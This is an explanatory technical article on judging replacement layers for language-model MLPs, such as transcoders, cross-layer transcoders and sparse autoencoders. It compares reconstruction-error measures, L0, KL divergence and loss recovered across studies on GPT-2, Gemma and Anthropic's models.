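# Reconstruction error as a test of whether a replacement layer computes what the original MLP computes

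## What a replacement layer is and how its error is computed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the individual steps of its computation. Some parts of a language model are very hard to explain this way, so researchers often train a substitute whose units are easier to interpret and study that instead. The substitute is called a replacement layer, and studying it is only worthwhile if it computes what the original computes. To check this, researchers usually give both layers the same input and measure the distance between their outputs, which is called the reconstruction error. The term is used for several different quantities, which can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same data.

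### The MLP layer and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, and at the top the model converts it into a probability for every token that might come next. Each block has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block as

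$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where *l* numbers the blocks, *t* the tokens and *h* the attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. Both lines are sums. Neither part overwrites the running vector; each adds its own output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and they speak of layers reading from it and writing to it. For one token, then, the whole direct effect of an MLP is the single vector that it adds, and a replacement has to supply that vector.

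Inside the MLP is a wide hidden layer of neurons. Most recent open models use a gated form, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

The layer multiplies its input *x* by two weight matrices, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the output of σ by the other result, entry by entry. Each entry of the product is one neuron's activation. The activation scales a fixed vector, the neuron's column of the matrix W_down, and the layer's output is the sum of the scaled columns. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, *x* has 2,560 entries and each MLP has 10,240 neurons.

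The standard objection to explaining a model neuron by neuron is that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If that is right, a much wider layer with only a few units active at a time might have room to give each concept its own unit. This hope led the field to sparse replacement layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski dispute part of this account, since they find the strongest activations of single neurons about as interpretable as those of learned units.

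### The transcoder

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each hidden unit is a *feature* and has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what the feature detects, and the better the input lines up with this vector, the larger the feature's activation. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by the activation. The output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant bias vector, b_dec.

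The replacement layer is formally another MLP, but it is much wider than the original and only a small part of it is active at once. A transcoder that Google released for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 features per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons in the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski count 47 features active on an average token in a layer about two thirds of the way up the model. A good feature can be described in a phrase. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues found one that fires on semicolons inside citations, such as a semicolon separating two author–year references in the same brackets.

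The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Minimizing the squared distance brings the transcoder's output closer to the MLP's. The other term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a coefficient λ₁. The researcher sets λ₁ to decide how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features on every token.

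This penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so a transcoder can lower it by making every active feature slightly too weak, though it loses some accuracy. To avoid this, the later TopK design replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, keeps a penalty but first multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector and applies the tanh function to the result. Tanh flattens out for large values, so the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. Multiplying by the decoder vector's length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, which would leave the output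 unchanged.

Researchers use transcoders because they make connections between layers simple. Suppose feature *i* in one layer writes to the residual stream and feature *j* in a later layer reads from it at the same token. The direct contribution of *i* to *j* is the activation of *i* times the dot product of *i*'s decoder vector and *j*'s encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the text, so a researcher can compute the dot product once from the weights and use it for every input. A path through an original MLP has no such fixed number, because the MLP's response to a small change in its input varies from one input to the next.

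### Per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and sparse autoencoders

The transcoder above is a *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) because its features write only to the output of their own layer. Replacing every MLP in a model requires training a separate PLT for each one.

A *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, is a set of transcoders whose features may also write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If a^ℓ′ stands for the feature activations at layer ℓ′, Ameisen and colleagues compute the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ as

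$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The prediction for layer 5, for instance, draws on features from layers 1 to 5. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the sparsity penalty. Each feature needs its own decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers. Setting all the cross-layer decoders to zero leaves a set of PLTs, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) calls PLTs a degenerate case of CLTs.

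The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is older than either and looks almost the same. It reconstructs an activation vector from that same vector. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the two losses side by side. With *x* for the MLP's input, *y* for its output and E for the average over the data, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - W^{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}\,y) \rVert_2^2$$

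$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x) \rVert_2^2$$

An SAE on MLP outputs and a transcoder are both trained to reconstruct the MLP's output *y*. The SAE receives *y* as its input and only has to describe it sparsely, while the transcoder has to predict *y* from the MLP's input *x*. The SAE can't replace the MLP, because the MLP has to run first to produce *y*. A transcoder's reconstruction error therefore measures how well a sparse layer can predict the MLP's output, while an SAE's measures how well a sparse sum can express it.

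### From squared error to a percentage

Let y_t be the original MLP's output on token *t*, ŷ_t the replacement's output on the same token, and T the number of tokens. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert^2$$

The squared length is the sum of the squared differences over all output dimensions, and this sum is then averaged over tokens. Some code also averages over dimensions, which for Gemma 3 4B would divide the error by 2,560.

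A raw MSE is hard to interpret even when this is clear, because it depends on how large the outputs are. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains transcoders on an image-generating model, gives an idea of the spread: the typical size of an MLP output varied about 13-fold between parts of that one model. Two replacements that were each off by a tenth of the true output could then have squared errors about 170 times apart. So researchers divide. *Normalised MSE* (NMSE) is a loose name for MSE divided by some measure of the size of the true output, and the natural choice is the mean squared length:

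$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t \rVert^2}$$

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides by the variance of the true output around its mean ȳ instead, and *explained variance* is whatever is left over:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

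The two divisors can give very different errors for the same replacement layer. For example, if an MLP's true outputs on a dataset of two tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the replacement returns (10, 0) for every input, then it is off by exactly 1 in the second coordinate on each token, so the MSE is 1. The squared length of each true output is 100 + 1 = 101, and dividing by that gives 1/101, or about 1%. But the mean of the true outputs is (10, 0), and each of them lies at distance 1 from it, so the variance is 1 and the FVU is 1/1, or 100%.

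| Measure | Error | Divisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error over squared length | 1 | 101 | about 1% |
| Length of error over length of output | 1 | about 10.05 | about 10% |
| FVU | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The middle row uses a measure without squares, which also occurs in practice. All three results are correct, and they describe the same replacement, which ignores its input completely. The first coordinate is 10 for every token, so a bias can store it. The two tokens differ only in the part that the replacement gets wrong.

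The general relation is easy to derive. The mean squared length of the outputs is the squared length of their mean plus their variance, so

$$\text{NMSE} = \text{FVU} \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\lVert \bar{y} \rVert^2 + \text{variance}}$$

when NMSE uses squared length. It can never exceed the FVU, and it equals the FVU only if the mean output is zero. *Recovery of Linear Components* (2020), a work on compressing data, writes explained variance with the squared length as divisor and is entitled to, because it first shifts its data to have zero mean. Nobody has made that adjustment to the outputs of an MLP in a working language model.

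A layer that always returned zeros would have an NMSE of 100%, and one that always returned the average output would have an FVU of 100%. The average is the harder baseline to beat. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a publicly released transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B had an FVU of 0.15 with TopK but 0.99 with ReLU and the same weights, which is hardly better than returning a constant. The release did not state which activation function the transcoder used.

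FVU has no upper limit either. Suppose the replacement in the example returned (0, 1) and (0, −1), which match the varying part of the output but miss the constant. Its squared error would be 100 and its FVU 10,000%, while its NMSE would be 99%. Shabalin and Piotrowski report an FVU above 1 when they keep only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and make no other adjustment. They suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

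Percentages from different papers cannot be compared until the divisor is known, and the name of a measure does not reliably identify its divisor. *DifFRACT* divides by variance and calls the result a normalised loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe FVU as normalised L2 loss, where L2 is the ordinary length of a vector. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives formulas for two measures and applies both to the same replacement layers. By the measure in the middle row of the table, every layer has an error below 0.3. By explained variance, every layer is above 0.6, which means an FVU below 0.4. Squaring the 0.3 to get a squared error gives a bound of about 9%, compared with 40% for FVU. The two bounds may come from different layers, and the mean of a length is not exactly the root of a mean square, but the gap is large enough to reverse a ranking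 between two papers.

### What the average covers, and which input the replacement receives

Even with the same divisor, the result depends on how the errors are averaged. The formulas above sum the errors and sizes over all tokens and divide once at the end. An alternative is to compute a percentage for each token and average the percentages. Suppose one token has a squared output length of 100, another has 1, and the squared error is 1 on both. Dividing at the end gives 2/101, or about 2%, while averaging the percentages gives the mean of 1% and 100%, or about 50%. Tokens with very large outputs dominate the first figure, and tokens with small outputs dominate the second. The result also depends on which tokens are included. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, leave out the first two positions of every text.

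Dimensions raise the same issue. *DifFRACT* sums the variance over all dimensions before dividing, so a dimension that varies little has little effect on the result. Dividing separately for each dimension would give them all equal weight, but it would fail in the two-token example because the first coordinate has zero variance. A single figure for a whole model is usually an average over layers, as it is in Ameisen and colleagues' report, and this average can be low even when one layer has a high error.

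To compute a reconstruction error, a researcher runs the original model on some text, records the input and output of each MLP, feeds the recorded inputs to the replacement layers and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Each replacement layer therefore receives the same input as the MLP it replaces, as it does during training. This tests each layer under ideal conditions, because no error from a lower layer can reach it.

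A *replacement model* is the original model with one or more of its MLPs swapped for transcoders. When several are swapped at once, the transcoders at lower layers alter the residual stream, so those at higher layers receive vectors that the original model would not have produced. Ameisen and colleagues call these inputs "off-distribution". Ordinary reconstruction error is not measured on these inputs, so it does not show how large the transcoders' errors are on them.

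### Error and L0

An error figure is incomplete without L0, the average number of features with a nonzero activation on each token. A replacement layer with more active features can build its output from more vectors, so it can usually get closer to the target. But it is also harder to interpret, which defeats its purpose.

A transcoder with no active features returns its bias, and the best constant it can return is the mean output. The replacement in the two-token example did this, and its error was 1% of the squared length at an L0 of zero. If the original MLP has plain ReLU neurons, a transcoder with no limit on L0 could copy it neuron by neuron, using one feature for each. Its error would be zero, but it would be exactly as hard to interpret as the original. The error alone therefore can't show whether a replacement layer explains the original MLP, since a layer that explains nothing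 can have an error of 0% or 1%.

For this reason, careful comparisons use curves. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders and several SAEs on each of three models, varying the sparsity coefficient λ₁, and plotted accuracy against L0. If one method's curve lies on the better side everywhere, that method is more accurate at any level of sparsity. If researchers have only one transcoder of each kind, and one has lower error while the other has lower L0, they can't tell from those numbers which is preferable.

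Ameisen and colleagues report each error with its L0. Their largest CLT on an 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88, and their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. The two CLTs imitate different models, so these figures don't show that one CLT is better than the other. Width also matters, because a layer with more features can often reach a lower error at the same L0.

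L0 also depends on whether active features are counted in one layer or across the whole replacement model. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder has 47 active features per token in a single layer. If all 34 layers were like it, the whole replacement model would have about 1,600 active features per token. Ameisen and colleagues mention about a hundred per token position for their whole replacement model.

### Outputs, predictions and internal steps

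Reconstruction error, in any form, measures only how closely the replacement layer's outputs match the original MLP's, but people who use replacement layers generally want to claim more than that.

They may want to claim that the model's predictions match: put the replacement into the model, and the model still gives the same probabilities for the next token. This is *behavioural faithfulness*. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep it apart from reconstruction under the name of replacement, and they measure it mainly by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the replacement model gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, then

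$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and researchers average it over many tokens. Suppose the original model gives 90% to one word and 10% to another, while the replacement model gives them 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives about 0.31.

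A cruder measure is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models rank the same token highest. They do in this example, so top-1 agreement would show no difference. Dunefsky and colleagues use a third measure, the increase in the model's prediction loss after they replace an MLP with its transcoder.

The strongest claim is *mechanistic faithfulness*, which means that the replacement reaches its output through the same internal steps as the original. Anyone who traces a chain of features through a replacement model and then says that the original model reasons that way is making this claim, knowingly or not. Researchers have not agreed on a single way to measure it. Ameisen and colleagues make the same change to the replacement and the original, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream, and compare the effects in later layers. Others compare the two layers' Jacobians,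 the matrices that describe how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, or look for the original's own neurons among the learned features.

The word "faithfulness" on its own is ambiguous between these claims. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for both the squared-error term in their training loss and the change in the model's prediction loss. The chess study uses it for explained variance. Ameisen and colleagues add "mechanistic" to refer to the internal steps.

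## Replacing one MLP in GPT-2: squared error and change in prediction

Dunefsky and colleagues, who ran the first careful tests of transcoders, used squared error only for training. To judge a finished transcoder, they put it into a language model in place of one MLP and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Later work has built on this procedure but changed the sparsity penalty, replaced many MLPs at once, and often measured KL divergence instead of loss.

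### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which has 120 million parameters, and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for the largest model. They trained the transcoders on 60 million tokens of web text, using the loss given in the previous section.

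They measured prediction by cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A cross-entropy of 3.35 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e^−3.35, or 3.5%. They computed cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens with the original MLP and again with the transcoder, and took the difference.

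To have a baseline for the rise in loss, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also put SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs into the model. On the curves of loss against L0, the transcoders were as good as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. In *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (2024), a forum post on the same project, they explain that this surprised them because transcoders have the harder task and they had expected them to do worse.

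The comparison slightly favours transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for the SAEs as well. They concede that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead. They give exact figures for one closely matched pair, on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, where the transcoder had a loss of 3.35 nats with 44 active features and an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs had a loss of 3.36 nats with 48. In a blind reading of 50 features from each, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The transcoders were therefore about as good as SAEs, the standard tool of the time, but the comparison can't show whether SAEs were good enough.

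### Loss recovered

For an absolute scale, Dunefsky and colleagues drew two fixed lines on their plots. The lower line was the loss of the original model, and the upper line was the loss when the MLP returns its average output on every token. Researchers often turn two such bounds into a percentage, called *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{repl}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

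L_orig is the loss of the original model, L_repl is the loss with the replacement in place, and L_abl is the loss after ablating (disabling) the layer. A score of 100% means that the replacement leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% means that it is no better than disabling the layer.

A researcher can disable a layer by making it return either zeros or its average output. Zeros usually raise the loss more because later layers were trained with the constant part of the output present. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, and it rises to 3.1 with a transcoder, 3.2 with the average output, and 4.0 with zeros.

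| Baseline | Score of the transcoder | Score of a constant layer that returns the average |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (4.0 − 3.1)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 90% | (4.0 − 3.2)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 80% |
| Average output | (3.2 − 3.1)/(3.2 − 3.0) = 50% | (3.2 − 3.2)/(3.2 − 3.0) = 0% |

Both rows use the same transcoder. When the baseline is zeros, most of the transcoder's 90% score comes from matching a constant that a single bias vector could supply. Reconstruction error has the same problem when it is divided by the squared length of the MLP's output.

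Papers differ on this choice. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post on SAE evaluation, notes that an SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and the SAE Lens library both use the zero baseline. The post uses 2 − L_repl/L_orig, which involves no ablation and falls to zero only when the loss doubles. The transcoder in the example scores 97% by that formula. The post warns against comparing such scores across papers without converting them.

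The score overstates the quality of a replacement most when ablation destroys the model completely, as zeroing the whole residual stream might. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a model that guessed uniformly among them would have a loss of log 50,000, or 10.8 nats. In their forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues report that GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.59 nats on their text, and 4.23 after they replaced all twelve MLPs with transcoders, which lets errors build up from layer to layer. Against a baseline of uniform guessing, that replacement model would score 91%, even though a rise of 0.64 nats means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen to a little over half of what it was.

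Another weakness of loss recovered is that it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, notes that a replacement model can keep that probability fixed while it changes all the others. If the original gives three tokens 30%, 60% and 10%, the replacement gives them 30%, 10% and 60%, and the first token is the right one, then the loss is the same and loss recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is about 0.90 nats, which is large, and Gurnee prefers KL for this reason. One commenter on the post was less sure, because some of the differences on wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. That seems right for small differences among unlikely tokens, but it doesn't apply to the example, where the most likely token has changed.

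### A circuit and two features

An average over millions of tokens can also hide damage to one skill. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at a skill that Hanna and colleagues had already studied in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model favours two-digit endings greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues had traced much of this to the MLP in layer 10 (the eleventh of twelve, since numbering starts at zero) and described what its neurons do.

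The transcoder test used 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit number. For a prompt with the year *y*, the score is the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others:

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied over the prompts, kept the top *k* and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. The features were also interpretable. For example, several activate on years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow.

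But the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance, and adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raises the scores of all two-digit endings by similar amounts, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop. This explanation is incomplete, because their measure turns the scores of the two-digit tokens into probabilities, and adding exactly the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. The drop must come from differences in how much the feature raises each score, or arise indirectly, for example through the feature's effect on the last layer. Removing this one feature from the transcoder improved its performance on the task, although training had added the feature to bring the transcoder's output closer to the MLP's.

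In another of their case studies, a feature in layer 8 fires on "caught" when the word is a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The ratio fell from about 25 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, so the replacement model had largely lost the grammatical distinction. With the same layers replaced, the citation feature from the previous section fell from about 12 to about 5 on two sample citations, but it still treated a citation with a comma and one without a comma alike. An average error would not show that the citation feature's signal had become weaker while the "caught" feature had begun to respond to something else.

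### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

Squared error treats every direction of the output alike, while the rest of the model may react strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all to a change in another. A short calculation makes this precise. Let *y* be the MLP's true output on a token, *e* the replacement's error, and L the prediction loss as a function of that output. For a small error,

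$$L(y+e) \approx L(y) + g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

The vector *g* is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction. The matrix *H* holds the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves.

If an output has two dimensions, a gradient of zero and curvature H = diag(100, 1), the errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both give a squared reconstruction error of 0.01. But the first raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 and the second by ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005, a hundredfold difference. A replacement with a larger squared error can even predict better. An error of (0, 0.5) has 25 times the squared size of (0.1, 0) but raises the loss by only 0.125.

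The zero gradient is a simplification. On a single token the cross-entropy usually has a slope, so an error can lower the loss by luck, and some of these gains and losses cancel in the average. For KL divergence the simplification is exact, since KL has its minimum, zero, where the two models agree. *QAM-W* (2026), a work on compressing the weights of language models, writes out the second-order formula as

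$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F_p\, \delta$$

where δ is the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and F_p is a matrix that depends only on the original probabilities. With two possible tokens at 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is ½ × 0.09 × (δ₁ − δ₂)². A logit error of (0.1, 0.1) therefore costs nothing, and one of (0.1, −0.1), which has the same length, costs 0.0018 nats. *QAM-W* draws the same lesson for compression: the actual KL can be far below the worst case when the noise does not line up with the sensitive directions.

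By the same formula, an error of length ε in a random direction raises the loss on average by ½ε² times the mean curvature, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of *H* divided by the number of dimensions. Suppose that one of GPT-2 small's 768 directions has curvature 100 and the others have curvature 1. An error of length 0.1 in the sensitive direction raises the loss by 0.5. A random error of that length raises it by about 0.0056 on average, roughly 90 times less, because almost all of the error is in directions with low curvature.

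One remedy is to train on the predictions themselves. "End-to-end" SAEs do this by minimising the KL divergence of the final output instead of the squared error at the layer. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, note that these SAEs generally have high reconstruction error and low KL, as the calculation allows. In Gemma 3, a selection of the MLP's own neurons can also have a worse FVU than a transcoder but a better KL, even without special training.

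The expansion holds only for small errors, and the errors of real replacement layers may be too large for it. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations of GPT-2 small increasingly far along a fixed direction, the KL typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. At best, a quadratic describes the start of this curve. However, the dependence on direction doesn't require the quadratic to hold, and experiments can test for it.

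### Gurnee's test

Gurnee ran such a test in March 2024 on SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. For each activation vector *x*, Gurnee computed the SAE's reconstruction and its distance ε from *x*, then picked a random point also at distance ε from *x*, so both substitutes had the same squared error. Gurnee put each into the model in turn and compared the resulting KL divergence.

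The SAE reconstructions gave a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points, depending on the layer, whereas the two would be about equal if only the size of an error mattered. The rise in cross-entropy showed a similar gap. For SAEs on the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected this, since a residual-stream SAE replaces the summed output of all earlier layers, while an attention SAE replaces only one layer's contribution.

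When Gurnee changed a single token in each text, the KL on that token was still more than twice as high for the SAE as for random errors. The gap therefore does not arise only because SAE errors on neighbouring tokens point the same way and add up while random errors cancel. Shrinkage, the tendency of the sparsity penalty to make features too weak, did not explain the gap either. Nor did rare words, since the gap had almost no correlation with token frequency. The gap varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared the SAE's error on individual tokens with 500 random errors, and many SAE reconstructions raised the KL about as much as a typical random error, while many others raised it far more.

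Gurnee took the result as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, and that lowering reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. The commenters offered interpretations more favourable to SAEs. One argued that later layers depend on the activation vector's components along particular directions, and are insensitive to small changes in each. A random vector is almost at right angles to all of those directions, so it has little effect. An SAE that has learned roughly the right directions will make its errors along them, where they have more effect. On this account, a large gap is weak evidence in favour of the SAE. Gurnee replied that, if this were right, the SAE's error should be among the worst cases on every token, and that the variation between tokens did not fit this. Another suggestion was that random noise in all directions is an unfair baseline, because real activations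 vary much more in some directions than in others.

Lee and Heimersheim tested the last idea. They made new random errors whose direction was the difference between two activations from unrelated tokens. In another version, they used two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They confirmed Gurnee's finding when they compared SAE errors with ordinary random noise. When they used the more realistic errors instead, the gap mostly disappeared, and in layer 6 the SAE errors had almost the same KL as the realistic ones. Results varied considerably in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

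Their paper also corrects an earlier baseline, which moved the activation towards another activation. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so the change partly removes the original, and this alone has a large effect. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which found GPT-2 more sensitive to steps towards activations the model had produced than to steps in random directions.

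After this correction, "pathological" is too strong a word for SAE errors, at least in the middle of GPT-2 small. But the correction doesn't make reconstruction error look like a better measure of damage, because it shows that two kinds of random error of equal length have very different effects on the output.

These results are all for SAEs, and there appears to be no published counterpart for transcoders. The test would be easy to adapt. One could measure the distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, add random errors of the same length to the MLP's output, and compare the resulting KL with the transcoder's. Since a transcoder replaces the contribution of a single layer, the low ratios for attention SAEs are probably a better guide than those for residual-stream SAEs. However, a transcoder can fail to compute something that an SAE is given in the MLP's output, and there is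 no way to know in advance whether such errors fall in directions that strongly affect the prediction. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders and SAEs increase cross-entropy by about the same amount, and left comparing the errors to future work.

### A lower error from a linear path

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the input activation can predict and a part that it can't. The predictable part is about half of the error, and both parts contribute to the rise in loss when the SAE is inserted into the model. The paper suggests that the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the SAE itself introduces the rest.

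If a linear function can predict some of a replacement's error, the obvious way to reduce the error is to add that function to the replacement. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did this for transcoders in 2025. Their *skip transcoder* has an extra matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They reported a lower reconstruction error than for ordinary transcoders, with features that were just as interpretable.

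Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because training could set W_skip to zero and get an ordinary transcoder back. W_skip is dense, so every entry of the input can affect every entry of the output on every token. In GPT-2 small it would have 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000, none of which count towards L0. In the extreme case of an MLP that acts linearly on the data, a skip transcoder could reach zero error with no active features.

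In a less extreme and more realistic example, suppose the true output has a variance of 100, an ordinary transcoder leaves an error of 20, the best linear map on its own leaves 40, and a skip transcoder leaves 15. The skip transcoder has the lower FVU, at 15% against 20%. But the ordinary transcoder's features account for 80 units of variance, while the skip transcoder's features add only 25 to the 60 that a linear map could have supplied without them. The skip transcoder is therefore the better choice for someone who wants an accurate substitute, but there is less reason to choose it for explaining the output by readable features.

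There is still a good argument for the linear path. If an MLP acts partly like a linear map, an ordinary transcoder has to imitate that map with sparse features, which is a poor use of them and may produce features that correspond to nothing in the model. The linear path also keeps the main convenience of transcoders, because the connection it adds between two features is the same for every input. If the earlier feature has decoder vector *d* and the later feature has encoder vector *c*, that connection is c·(W_skip d).

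A fixed number still doesn't explain why the map connects those two features. An MLP in GPT-2 also has no separate linear path and does any linear computation through its neurons, so a small error that depends heavily on W_skip is weak evidence that the replacement follows the same internal steps. A paper that uses skip transcoders should therefore report the error of the best linear map alone next to the total. The FVU already compares a replacement with the best constant, but the best linear function is a harder baseline and, for a skip transcoder, a fairer one.

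## Replacing every MLP at once: Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder

When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs of GPT-2 small with transcoders that each wrote only to its own layer, the loss rose by 0.64 nats. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can also write to later layers, and tested it much more thoroughly. In some tests, the replacement model runs on its own. In others, they add corrections that make it match the original exactly on one prompt, so a matching output on that prompt is no evidence that the replacement is accurate.

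### Running the replacement on its own

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model called 18L. The first layer of 18L has no MLP, so its CLT has 17 layers. The total number of features ranged from 300,000 to 10 million for 18L and from 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. Reconstruction error fell as the CLTs grew, to about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. They call these errors "normalized" but don't say what they divided by. The L0 of 88 for 18L covers the whole CLT, so only about five features per layer are active on an average token, although each layer's output also draws on features from earlier layers.

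To test the whole replacement, Anthropic ran 18L with the CLT supplying every MLP output. Attention worked as usual, but on a residual stream that the CLT had already altered. The largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. It did better than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features, and better than the model's own neurons with all weak activations set to zero.

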